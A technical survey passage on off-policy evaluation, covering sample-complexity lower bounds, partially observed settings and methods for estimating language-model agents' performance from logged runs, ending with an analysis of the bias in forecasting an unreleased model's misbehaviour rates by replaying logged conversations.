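Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a better log always exists. An adviser who knows all the candidate environments, but not which one is real, chooses in advance which states and actions to log. The log then gives the exact rewards and transition probabilities there, as if from infinitely many samples. Some discounted tasks with no last step and linear value functions still need roughly (1/(1−γ))^d logged state-action pairs, where γ is the discount factor and d is the number of features.

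The difficulty comes from the Bellman equation. Let φ be the features of a logged pair, φ⁺ those of the pair that follows under the target policy, and θ the unknown weights. Then

θ·φ = r + γ θ·φ⁺, or θ·(φ − γφ⁺) = r

The operator chose the pair to learn about the direction φ, but its reward gives information about φ − γφ⁺. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the log has two pairs with features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each followed by a pair with features (8/9, 0). The differences are (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), so the log determines the second weight but gives no information about the first.

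Feature vectors have length at most 1, so at γ = 0.9, γφ⁺ can cancel at most 0.9 in any direction. A pair whose first feature exceeded 0.9 would therefore determine the first weight. But the adviser doesn't know which direction will be cancelled, and the number of small regions to check grows exponentially with the number of features. With γ = 0.99 and eleven features, Zanette's bound is more than five million pairs.

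This bound grows exponentially with the number of features, not with the length of the task. It does not hold when the task has a last step, because the operator can then solve for the final weights exactly and work backwards with d pairs per step. Collecting data in rounds also helps. In the related problem of finding the best policy, the first transitions reveal the missing direction, and Zanette shows that d + 1 one-step runs are enough.

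### When the log covers every reachable state

A bounded state ratio and a correct class of value functions are not enough, even together. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a three-step example.

In a shopping-site example, the target policy's first action opens a random linked page. A linked page leads to a completed order, worth 1, with probability α and otherwise to a failure. The site also has unlinked pages, which no policy can reach. An unlinked page leads to an outcome Z, worth α/β, with probability β and otherwise to a failure, so every page has value α. The log contains sampled pages of both kinds but doesn't mark which are linked, and it never records the reward at Z.

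| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages that are linked | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a linked page leads to an order (α) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unlinked page leads to Z (β) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged pages followed by an order | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged pages followed by Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged pages followed by a failure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of the target policy | 1/4 | 1/2 |

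The target policy has twice the value in the second environment, yet the overall frequencies in the log are the same in both. The operator can tell the environments apart only from pages that appear more than once, and such repeats are rare on a large site. For instance, it is twice as common in the second environment for two visits to the same page to both lead to an order.

The state ratio (for states and actions) is at most 16 for every policy, and the class contains two functions, one of which is correct. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of pages. Because the constant in the proof is small, the proof shows only that about 500 samples are too few for a trillion pages. But the number of pages has no upper limit, so the state ratio, the horizon and the size of the class are not enough to bound the number of samples needed.

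Because an ordinary log wouldn't contain unreachable pages, Foster and colleagues built a second example in which policies generate all the logged data. The required number of samples in this example grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the state ratio or the effective horizon. But the log still consists of separate transitions. Complete runs would solve the three-step example immediately, because they would contain only linked pages.

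### Whole runs against separate steps

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that complete runs don't help in the worst case. For some problems with two actions, a class of two value functions and a state ratio of order T³, any method needs a number of complete runs exponential in T.

They explain that if every function in the class gives two states the same values, and states rarely appear twice in the log, the operator can do no better than merge the two. The merged state's transitions are then an average over the log, which may look nothing like the target policy's behaviour.

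In their example, each step has three states. The target policy moves from the first to the second and then to the third, where it stays from step 3 onwards. The class merges the first two states. The log contains far more visits to the first than to the second, so in the merged model the target policy seems to stay in the merged state at almost every step. After 20 steps, about 3% of the target policy's runs are still there in the merged model, while the behaviour policy is there in about one run in a million. The ratio between the two is more than 20,000 and roughly doubles with every step.

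Complete runs could reveal the true movement because they show several steps in a row. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues insert many extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, one action keeps the state unchanged, and the other replaces it with a random draw from the log's distribution at that point. The target policy always keeps the state unchanged. The behaviour policy picks either action with equal probability, so it almost certainly redraws the state at least once before the next original step. Each logged run then carries no more information than a set of unrelated transitions.

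Few real environments scramble their state like this, and Jia and colleagues leave open how much complete runs help in ordinary cases.

### Assumptions that restore polynomial sample sizes

Each of the following assumptions brings the required data back to a polynomial in T:

- **Bellman completeness**, with a bounded state ratio. This is a demanding condition in the three-step example. Updating the first environment's value function with the second environment's transitions gives 1/2 on linked pages and 1/6 on unlinked ones, so the class would need a separate function for every possible set of linked pages.
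- **A correct class for the state ratio** as well as one for the value function. The true ratio is zero on unlinked pages, so this class would also have to list every possible set.
- **Stronger coverage**, in which the log contains every state that can follow any other state, whether or not a policy can reach it. A log of this kind would include Z and its reward. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that a correct value class is then sufficient.
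- **A small shift at every step.** Wang and colleagues bound the error of least squares by a product of T factors, each of which measures how far the features one step ahead under the target policy depart from the logged ones. If every factor is 1.1, the product after fifty steps is 117.
- **A deterministic environment**, with a bounded state ratio and a correct value class. Foster and colleagues point out that their examples need random transitions for this reason.
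- **A correct class of models** of the environment that is not too large, again with a bounded state ratio.

Jia and colleagues also prove, without needing any of these, that about C̄ T⁶/ε⁴ samples give an estimate within ε of the true value if no ratio for merged states exceeds C̄. This ratio is therefore close to the right measure of difficulty when the operator has only a correct value class. It never exceeds the largest one-step ratio raised to the power T, which sets the number of samples importance sampling needs.

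### If the state is the whole history

The discussion so far assumed that the operator could see the state, even if the features described it poorly. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the latent state s_t has the Markov property, but the log contains only an observation o_t that depends on it. On a shopping site, the latent state might include stock levels and session timers, while the observation is the page.

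Observations alone are generally not Markov, so the operator has to use the entire history h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t) as the state. The environment's responses then cancel from the state ratio, just as they do from a trajectory weight:

d_t^π(h_t) / d_t^μ(h_t) = Π_{k<t} π(a_k|h_k)/μ(a_k|h_k) = ρ_{1:t−1}

State weighting reduces variance by averaging over the routes into a state. When the state is the full history, only one route leads to each state, so the state ratio equals the cumulative ratio, which is ρ_{1:t} when the current action is included. State weighting then becomes per-decision importance sampling, and double reinforcement learning becomes the ordinary doubly robust estimator. In the running example, the largest state ratio after twenty steps is 1.8^20, or about 127,000.

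Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, add that the guarantees for fitted Q evaluation depend on the same ratio, so they become exponential too. The hidden state is enough to cause all this, even if both policies are memoryless, meaning that they act only on the current observation.

### Value functions that read the future

If the operator could see the latent state, the ratio between latent states might be small. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, found a way to benefit from this without seeing the state. They replace the value function with a function g of the next few observations and actions in the log, chosen so that

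E_μ[ g(future) | s ] = V^π(s) for every latent state s

Suppose an item is either in stock, in which case the target policy is worth 1, or out of stock, in which case it is worth 0. The page never states which, but a "fast delivery" label appears 80% of the time when the item is in stock and 30% of the time when it isn't. The function g must satisfy

0.8 g(label) + 0.2 g(no label) = 1

0.3 g(label) + 0.7 g(no label) = 0

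The solution is g(label) = 1.4 and g(no label) = −0.6. Neither number is a possible value of the policy, but averaging them over the log gives the correct value. If half the items are in stock, the label appears 55% of the time, and the estimate is 0.55 × 1.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.5.

In practice the operator doesn't know these percentages and has to learn g from the log. The function satisfies a Bellman equation given the latent state. Since the past affects the future only through that state, the equation also holds on average given the recent history H:

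E_μ[ ρ_t (r_t + γ g(next future)) − g(future) | H ] = 0

The recent history thus stands in for the latent state, a role economists call an instrumental variable. As with state ratios, the operator searches for the g that minimizes the worst violation of the equation, but here the test functions depend on the history. The equation contains a single one-step ratio, however long the horizon is.

The method needs futures that contain enough information about the latent state for g to exist, and histories that contain enough for the equation to identify g. If the number of latent states is finite, there must be at least as many distinct futures as states, and at least as many distinct histories. The method also needs overlap between the two policies on latent states and actions, and a form of Bellman completeness. The error bound has no explicit exponential dependence on the horizon. It can grow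 exponentially with the length of the futures and histories used as inputs, but these may be much shorter than the run.

Uehara and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole, with noise added to all four measurements. They used 1,000 logged runs of 100 steps, a history of three steps and a future of one step. The method had a lower mean squared error than both importance sampling and a similar method that treated the noisy measurements as the state.

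### When the function itself grows exponentially

The error bound also depends on the largest value of g, and Zhang and Jiang showed that this can make the bound grow exponentially again. If the label in the stock example appeared 55% of the time for items in stock and 45% for the others, g would have to be 5.5 when the label appears and −4.5 when it doesn't. Over long futures, one valid choice of g is the total future reward times the product of all future ratios, which is another form of importance sampling. Solving the equations for g directly, as in the example, also gives a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the future.

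They therefore introduced outcome coverage, a condition under which some valid g stays moderate. It concerns how well the behaviour policy covers the target policy from the current step onwards, whereas the usual coverage conditions concern the steps before it. If the two policies are identical, g can be the sum of the future rewards, which never exceeds T when each reward is at most 1.

A second condition, belief coverage, requires the histories in the log to produce beliefs varied enough to expose errors in the states that the target policy reaches. A belief is the probability of each latent state given the history so far. Suppose a candidate g is wrong by +1 in one latent state and −1 in the other. After a history that makes the first state 90% likely, the average violation is 0.8, which is easy to detect. If every history leaves the odds near 51 to 49, the average violation is only about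 0.02, one-fiftieth of the error in each state, and is easy to miss.

Under both conditions, the guarantee for memoryless target policies is polynomial in every quantity, including the horizon, and doesn't depend explicitly on the number of latent states.

### Target policies with long memory

A policy with memory may act differently in the same latent state, depending on what it remembers, so its value depends on both. If it remembers everything, the relevant state is the pair (s_t, h_t). The probability of s_t given h_t is the same under both policies, because the history already includes the actions taken. That probability therefore cancels, and the ratio for the pair is again ρ_{1:t−1}, even if the latent state is known.

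Short memory is less of a problem. If the target policy remembers k steps, the behaviour policy is memoryless and no one-step ratio exceeds 1.8, the ratio for latent state and memory together is at most 1.8^k times the largest ratio for latent states alone. Uehara and colleagues mention an Atari-playing system that acts on four frames and OpenAI Five, which used a window of 16. The extra factor would be at most about 10 for the Atari system and 12,000 for OpenAI Five, regardless of the length of the run. There is no such limit for a language-model agent that acts on its whole context.

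In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) studied target policies that depend on the whole history. They proved hardness results for model-free methods, which fit value functions without first modelling the environment. The results cover several settings, which differ in whether the behaviour policy is memoryless and whether it takes one observation or several to reveal the latent state.

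The same paper also proves that a simple model-based algorithm avoids some of this hardness, so model-based and model-free methods can achieve different things from the same log. The result favors learned simulators when the agent has a long memory, but it assumes that the operator's class of models contains a correct description of the environment. That assumption is more plausible for a model of a small website than for a model of its customers.

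The table shows how the required data grow with the horizon. An exponential entry means that at least one problem satisfying the assumptions needs that much data, so evaluation from a particular log may be easier.

| Assumptions | Growth of the required data with T | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-step ratios of at most C, no use of states | Up to C^T | Importance sampling |
| Few observed states, bounded state ratio | Polynomial | Xie and colleagues |
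| Bounded state ratio, Bellman-complete value class | Polynomial | Fitted Q evaluation |
| Bounded state ratio, correct classes for value and ratio | Polynomial | Minimax state weighting |
| Bounded state ratio, correct value class only | Exponential, even with complete runs | Jia and colleagues |
| The same, with separate transitions that include unreachable states | Unbounded at three steps, as the number of states grows | Foster and colleagues |
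| Linear values for every policy, all feature directions covered | At least of order (d/2)^T | Wang and colleagues |
| Linear values, discounted task with no end, best possible log | About (1/(1−γ))^d, exponential in the number of features | Zanette |
| Hidden state, memoryless target policy, outcome and belief coverage, suitable function classes | Polynomial | Zhang and Jiang (2024) |
| Hidden state, target policy that uses the whole history, model-free method | No polynomial guarantee in several settings | Zhang and Jiang (2025) |
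| The same, with a correct class of models | Polynomial in some of those settings | Zhang and Jiang (2025) |

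## Estimating a language-model agent's success from logged runs, 2025 and 2026

Most of the conditions that make the estimators described so far do badly apply to language-model agents. Such an agent acts on its whole history, so the state ratio equals the cumulative ratio and weighting by states doesn't help. Each action is a text, so its probability is already a product over tokens before any multiplication across steps. The old model's probabilities are also often unavailable. Commercial interfaces may hide them, and Liu and colleagues point out that a log may mix versions and prompts, whose combined probabilities nobody can write down.

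### A log-ratio of 35 nats

The probabilities of long texts are so small that researchers work with their logarithms. A log-ratio of x nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, is a factor of e^x. Liu and colleagues measured the cumulative log-ratio between an old and a new agent on four text-based tasks, with the new agent taking a random action half the time. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, it reached 35 nats in either direction:

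e^35 ≈ 1.6 × 10^15

A run at +35 nats therefore counts about 10^30 times as much as a run at −35. This can happen without any single unusual step. ALFWorld runs stop after 30 steps, so 35 nats is about 1.2 nats per step, or a ratio of 3.2. If a command has five tokens, the ratio is only 1.26 per token. On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching an encyclopedia, the log-ratio reached 24 nats even though the logged runs averaged only 6.4 steps. The doubly robust estimates for one HotpotQA agent reached 6 × 10^20, although its true score lies between 0 and 1.

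Even these ratios are approximations, because an interface converts the model's text into a command that the environment accepts. In one logged run, the agent asked to go to the garbage can, where it already was, and the interface substituted a valid command that sent it to a cabinet. The exact probability of an executed command is the total probability of every text that the interface would convert into it, and nobody can list all those texts. Liu and colleagues instead used the probability that the model would write the command itself.

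The old agents also ran with their randomness switched off, so they always wrote the most likely text. Apart from a choice between two wordings of the instructions, the true probability of each output was 0 or 1, and overlap fails wherever the new agent would act differently. Importance weighting would have been unreliable on these logs even with exact ratios. To use importance weights, an operator has to leave some randomness in the agent that produces the log.

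Access to the logging model doesn't guarantee accurate probability ratios. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) recomputed probabilities for logged chat responses by feeding each response back through the models. One candidate was a copy of the logging model, so every ratio should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the effective sample size was only 26%.

### Sequence-level and token-level ratios in training

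The same product of ratios arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, because the responses in a training batch often come from a slightly older copy of the model. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the ratio for a whole sequence can vary by several orders of magnitude on long agent runs, letting a few samples dominate the batch.

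*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the importance ratios only up to the current token. This applies per-decision importance sampling, a method from 2000, to tokens, so each token's weight still includes the product of the ratios for earlier tokens.

A common alternative is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. This corrects the choice made at each point in a text, but the text before that point still comes from the old model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the new policy's value by

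A × T² × κ

where A is the largest advantage an action can have over the old policy's average, T is the number of tokens, and κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models at one token, taken at its largest for each position and averaged over positions. As in the simulation lemma, the bound grows with the square of the length. To guarantee an error below a tenth of A over 1,000 tokens, κ has to be below 10^−7. The pair of models mentioned earlier, with a mean squared ratio of 1.001 per token, has a κ of about 0.0005, for which the bound is 500 times A and guarantees nothing.

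*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a ratio for the whole response but normalises it by length, which amounts to averaging the log-ratio over tokens. A log-ratio of 35 nats over 1,000 tokens then becomes a factor of 1.04. This factor helps identify responses that have drifted too far from the current model, but it is no longer an importance weight, so an average that used it would not estimate the new policy's value. Such shortcuts are tolerable in training because the old copy of the model is usually only a few updates behind, but an operator who has moved an agent to a different language model cannot rely on the two models being that similar.

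*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) also simplifies evaluation by reducing each turn to two choices, which tool the coach uses and which style it adopts. The ratios therefore involve a few options instead of whole texts, and each turn is evaluated as a separate decision. The log covers only 23 sessions, and classifiers had to reconstruct the old coach's probabilities. For the choice of tool, the predicted and observed frequencies differed by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size can double a ratio when the true probability is 0.3. The study does not claim an unbiased value for whole conversations, since the old coach still led the conversation before each turn.

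### A simulator that alternates with the agent

Liu and colleagues avoid ratios by simulating the environment with a diffusion model, which they call the Autoregressive Diffusion World Model (ADWM). The earlier method of Goli and colleagues generates states and actions together, but a language-model agent has to read an observation before it can write its next action. ADWM therefore generates one observation at a time:

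1. Take a starting observation from the log and encode it as 64 numbers.
2. Convert these numbers into eight vectors that take the place of the page's text in the agent's input.
3. Let the agent write an action, and convert it into a valid command.
4. Starting from random noise, generate the 64 numbers of the next observation in 50 denoising steps, given the history and the command.
5. Predict the reward and whether the run has ended. If it has not, return to step 2.

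Liu and colleagues chose diffusion because a simulator that writes a page token by token can compound an early mistake, whereas ADWM generates each observation as a whole. Errors can still carry over from one observation to the next, and the paper gives no bound on their total. The method requires the new agent's weights because it feeds vectors directly into the agent and computes gradients through it. It doesn't require probabilities from the old agent.

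Three factors guide each predicted observation o′, given the history h and the action a:

p(o′|h) × p(a|o′, h)^ω × C(o′)^η

The first factor favours observations that usually follow such a history in the log, and the second favours those that fit the action. With ω = 1, their product is the ordinary prediction of o′ from h and a. The experiments use ω = 2, which exaggerates the effect of the action. The continuation factor, C(o′), multiplies the probabilities that the new agent would give to the actions in each continuation that the log makes likely after o′, then averages these products across continuations. It therefore favours observations after which the new agent would probably act as in the logged runs.

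This last factor is hard to justify. A website responds to a click in the same way whichever agent made it, so once h and a are fixed, the correct distribution of o′ doesn't depend on the new agent. Liu and colleagues start from the trajectory weight, which divides the new agent's probabilities by the old agent's, and then drop the old agent's probabilities because they are unknown. If they had kept the division, C(o′) would be an average of products of ratios, which equals 1 for every o′. They argue in their appendix that a perfect model of the log would reproduce the new agent's runs exactly, but their derivation omits the old agent's probabilities, so the claim is true only in special cases, such as when the old agent picks every action equally often.

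Suppose a search leads to a results page or an error page with equal probability, and each page offers two actions. On the results page, both agents take the first action 90% of the time, and on the error page, both choose evenly. Calculated one step ahead, C is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for the results page and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the error page. At full strength, the simulated site would show the results page 62% of the time instead of 50%.

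The experiments use a weaker version, with η at most 0.5 and a look-ahead of five steps. Even so, removing the factor lowered the rank correlation on the shopping task WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. The factor may therefore help to distinguish between agents even though it distorts the environment.

### What the ADWM tests show

Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on WebShop, ALFWorld, HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out science experiments in text. For each, they trained the simulator on 256 to 744 logged runs, none from the agent being evaluated. To obtain policies of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that agent's actions with random ones. They ran every variant live and compared the true ranking with the estimated one.

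ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82 over six tests. Weighted importance sampling averaged 0.48, fitted Q evaluation 0.10, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain importance sampling −0.61. The comparison makes ADWM look better than it should, because the other methods were unlikely to do well. Fitted Q evaluation, for instance, never used the new agent's choices. The model doesn't supply a probability for every command, so the researchers used the action with the highest fitted value instead.

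The strongly negative result for importance sampling probably comes from the random actions. If the new agent gives a logged command a probability of 0.0001 and there are 20 valid commands, making half the actions random raises that probability to about 0.025. Variants with more random actions therefore get larger weights and higher estimates, even though they succeed less often. In weighted importance sampling, a single run tends to carry nearly all the weight. The method's correlation was zero on both ALFWorld tests, and Liu and colleagues attribute its high correlations elsewhere to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

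The table gives the five tests that each use variants of a single agent. The last column, computed from the true success rates in the paper, shows the correlation from ignoring the log and assuming that more random actions mean less success.

| Task | ADWM | 95% interval | Range over five random seeds | Ranking by share of random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.90 |
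| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | −0.10 to 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.10 to 1.00 | 0.90 |

Simply assuming that a policy's value falls as its share of random actions rises matches or beats ADWM on every task. Liu and colleagues corrected the standard version of fitted Q evaluation because its formula built in this assumption, which gave it a score of about 0.9 on every test. In ADWM, the lower value of random actions comes from simulation, not from the formula, but knowing that random actions do worse doesn't help an operator choose between two competent agents. The sixth test is closer to that choice because it pools variants of two differently trained HotpotQA agents. ADWM's correlation there was 0.81, with an interval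 from 0.23 to 1.00, although random actions still account for much of the difference between the ten policies.

ADWM's estimated values are far from the true ones. When all actions are random, the two ALFWorld agents are the same policy, which never succeeded in the live runs. ADWM estimates its value at 0.54 with the first agent's simulator and 0.78 with the second's. The five estimates for the first agent all lie between 0.537 and 0.554, while its true success rate falls from 15% to zero. The training data for the first agent's simulator included only about nine successful runs, and the training procedure repeated each five times, which may have pushed the estimates up.

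The estimates may not be success rates. The main text describes the estimate as a sum of predicted rewards, but the algorithm in the appendix lists a bank of successes among its inputs and appears to score each simulated run by its highest cosine similarity at any step. Such a score could rank agents without being on the same scale as their success rates.

It's also unclear how much the agent can read on WebShop. Liu and colleagues tested whether the eight vectors identify the right page among eight candidates. The vectors did so 72% of the time on HotpotQA and about 10% of the time on WebShop, which is no better than guessing. WebShop was also the task where halving the 64 numbers completely reversed the ranking, giving a correlation of −1.00. The simulator's losses on held-out data had no consistent relation to the accuracy of its estimates, so an operator without live runs could not have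 told which version to trust.

### Simulators that write the page token by token

A language model can also simulate an environment by writing the environment's responses as text. ADWM was meant to improve on this approach. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GPT-4o runs: 40,000 each for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop. Seven agents, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then attempted the tasks in both the simulators and the real environments.

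The study was mainly about training agents, but its success rates can also be used to test off-policy evaluation. The table gives the rank correlation between real and simulated success rates across the seven agents, and the average gap between the two in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen-based simulator: correlation | Average gap | Llama-based simulator: correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
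| ALFWorld | 0.96 | 4.1 | 0.93 | 3.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.68 | 8.5 | 0.96 | 5.2 |
| WebShop | 0.93 | 8.4 | 0.79 | 6.0 |

This is better evidence than a test on five degraded copies of one agent, because the candidates are different models and the estimates are close to their true success rates. Only one of the seven candidates, GPT-4o, produced the log. Writing token by token evidently didn't ruin the estimates at this run length. However, the simulators had roughly a hundred times as many logged runs as ADWM. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld they also received a full description of the starting state, which included details the agent could not see and may be missing from an ordinary log.

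The agents' real success rates also varied widely, from 6% to 61% on WebShop, and the simulators still made serious errors. On ScienceWorld, the Qwen-based simulator estimated success rates of 50% for GPT-4 Turbo and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the real rates were 37% and 66%.

Some of these errors occur because the log is narrow. Li and colleagues trained one ScienceWorld simulator on 4,000 runs of GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. For four other agents with no runs in either log, the average gap was 11.3 points with the first simulator and 6.3 with the second. Runs from weaker agents are therefore worth keeping too.

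WebShop was harder to simulate because the simulator has to generate search results. When GPT-4o's choices in the simulator were replayed on the real site, they succeeded only 56% as often as its live runs. Starting the simulation from real search results raised that ratio to nearly 100%. This requires only a working search engine, which an operator can often query without placing an order.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) trains such a simulator so that the agent takes the same action on the predicted page as on the real one. The paper argues that similar wording is the wrong aim, because a predicted WebShop page can reproduce almost everything and still omit the one product the agent needs. Matching actions is more relevant to evaluation, although a simulator tuned to one agent's decisions may be less accurate for another agent.

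More recent simulators cover many environments at once, but their developers have mostly tested them for training agents. Agents trained with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reached 50.3% on a search task, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine. Part of that gain came from making the simulated search results more difficult than real ones, so it doesn't show that the simulator predicts real success rates. The simulator's fidelity also drops without a detailed starting state.

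### Evaluating single responses with few human labels

For a chatbot that answers one question, running the new model is cheap, but having people judge its answers is expensive. Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts and five policies, using GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. Self-normalised importance weighting ordered pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The best approach, which ordered 94% of pairs correctly, was to have each new model answer the prompts, score the answers with a cheaper judge model, and calibrate those scores on a small sample of expensive labels.

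Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. At 80%, the standard deviation of the weights is half their mean, so the estimate can differ from the log's plain average by at most half a standard deviation of the scores. The smoothing had removed much of the information about how the new policy differs from the old one. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show that an estimate is reliable if the operator altered the weights to raise it.

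Xiang and colleagues address the case where the only human labels are for an older model's responses. Their estimator, OTROPE, has the doubly robust form:

v̂ = (1/N) Σ_j ĝ(new response j) + Σ_i w_i × [ g(old response i) − ĝ(old response i) ]

Here g is the human rating and ĝ is the rating from a judge model, or the combined rating from several small ones. The first term is the average of ĝ over N new responses, and the second corrects that average using the judge's errors on the labelled old responses.

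The weights w_i replace the likelihood ratios. OTROPE converts every prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of moving one set of points onto another, to choose the weights that bring the old responses closest to the new ones. Because the weights are free to vary, the cheapest plan matches each new response to its nearest labelled neighbour, and w_i is the share of new responses matched to old response i. (In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each match over several neighbours.)

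Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.3 and rates short ones correctly. If 20% of the old answers are long, the judge's average error on the log is 0.06. If 90% of the new answers are long, the right correction is 0.27. OTROPE finds this correction if the embedding separates long answers from short ones.

The method needs the old responses to cover the same region of the embedding space as the new ones, which is much easier to satisfy than overlap between exact texts. It also assumes that the judge's error depends only on the embedding and varies smoothly with it. This second assumption can fail. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts that differ only by a negation may have nearly the same embedding, and a judge could be right about one and wrong about the other. If the judge becomes accurate everywhere, the estimate is consistent regardless of the weights.

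The error also depends on d_0, the number of dimensions in which the responses really vary. One part of the error shrinks like n^{−1/d_0}, where n is the number of labels. Halving that part takes 32 times as many labels with five dimensions and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preference data, where a model's value is the share of comparisons it wins against other models. The table shows the average error in estimates of that share made with a weighted combination of small judge models. The ratios for the two weighting methods came from a classifier because the models' probabilities were not available.

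| Dataset and target | Importance sampling | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| RewardBench 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| RewardBench 2, Claude and human responses | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

OTROPE's gains are clear on Chatbot Arena but less clear on RewardBench 2, where its error for Claude had a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten repetitions, several times its lead over the doubly robust estimator. With simple word counts in place of the embedding, the doubly robust estimator tied with OTROPE in one of four Chatbot Arena comparisons and beat it in another.

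OTROPE covers only single responses, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations and other multi-step tasks to future work. An operator could try treating a whole agent run as one long response, but the estimator requires unlabelled responses from the new model as well as labelled ones from the old. If the agent places orders or edits files, collecting the new model's responses would mean running it live.

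## Replaying logged conversations with a new model: OpenAI's deployment simulation, 2026

An operator can let a new model respond without letting the response take effect. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method that does this with logged conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. It calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the procedure:

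1. Pick a random user message from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. Keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each known kind, have a grader model label every new response. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
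5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

No user receives the new responses, so they can do no harm, and each prefix costs one response instead of a whole conversation.

### The bias from old prefixes

Here X is the target policy π, and Y is the behaviour policy μ. Let p(h) be the probability that the grader flags π's response to the prefix h. Then

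forecast = E_{h∼d^μ}[ p(h) ]

rate after release = E_{h∼d^π}[ p(h) ]

The new response comes from π itself, so the estimator needs no ratio for it. The estimator's variance is that of an ordinary proportion and doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. But the prefixes still come from μ. To correct for this, the operator would have to weight each prefix by d^π(h)/d^μ(h). Deployment simulation in effect sets this ratio to 1, like the guess w = 1 in the earlier shopping example. Since a prefix is a whole history, its true ratio is the cumulative ratio, so correcting the bias would bring back the curse of horizon.

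How large can the bias get? Suppose that after any given history, the two policies' next responses differ by at most α in total variation, and that users react in the same way to the same conversation. We can then pair a conversation with each model so that the two responses coincide with probability at least 1 − α at every turn. While they coincide, the users' messages do too. After t responses, the conversations are still identical with probability at least (1 − α)^t, so the two distributions of prefixes differ by at most

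1 − (1 − α)^t

The bias can't exceed this, because p(h) lies between 0 and 1. Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma uses the same argument for errors in a model of the environment.

| Earlier responses in the prefix | Bound, α = 0.01 | Bound, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 99 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

If we compare exact texts, α is close to 1, because two language models rarely write the same long response word for word. The bound is informative only if we count two responses as the same when they lead to the same continuations. Then α is the probability that the responses differ in a way that changes what follows.

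The bound is also too loose for rare behaviour, since a possible bias of 0.10 says nothing useful about a rate of 40 in 100,000. If the old log has overlap with the new model's prefixes, there is an exact relation for the relative error:

rate after release / forecast = average of d^π(h)/d^μ(h) over the prefixes where the new response was flagged

If a kind of misbehaviour occurs mostly after prefixes that are three times as common under the new model as in the logs, it will therefore be about three times as frequent as forecast.

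The actual bias can be anything from zero to nearly the whole value. In the running example, α is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the bound is practically 1 after 19 steps, but replaying any single step still gives the correct reward of 0.56 because the reward depends only on the latest action. The result changes under the earlier rule that a 20-step run earns nothing if it takes the first action 18 or more times. The new policy triggers this rule in 68% of its runs. Replaying only the last step, on prefixes from the old policy, triggers it in about one run in 3,000. That is close to the old policy's rate of one in 5,000, and a larger log would not correct the error.

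### Forecasts and outcomes in ChatGPT

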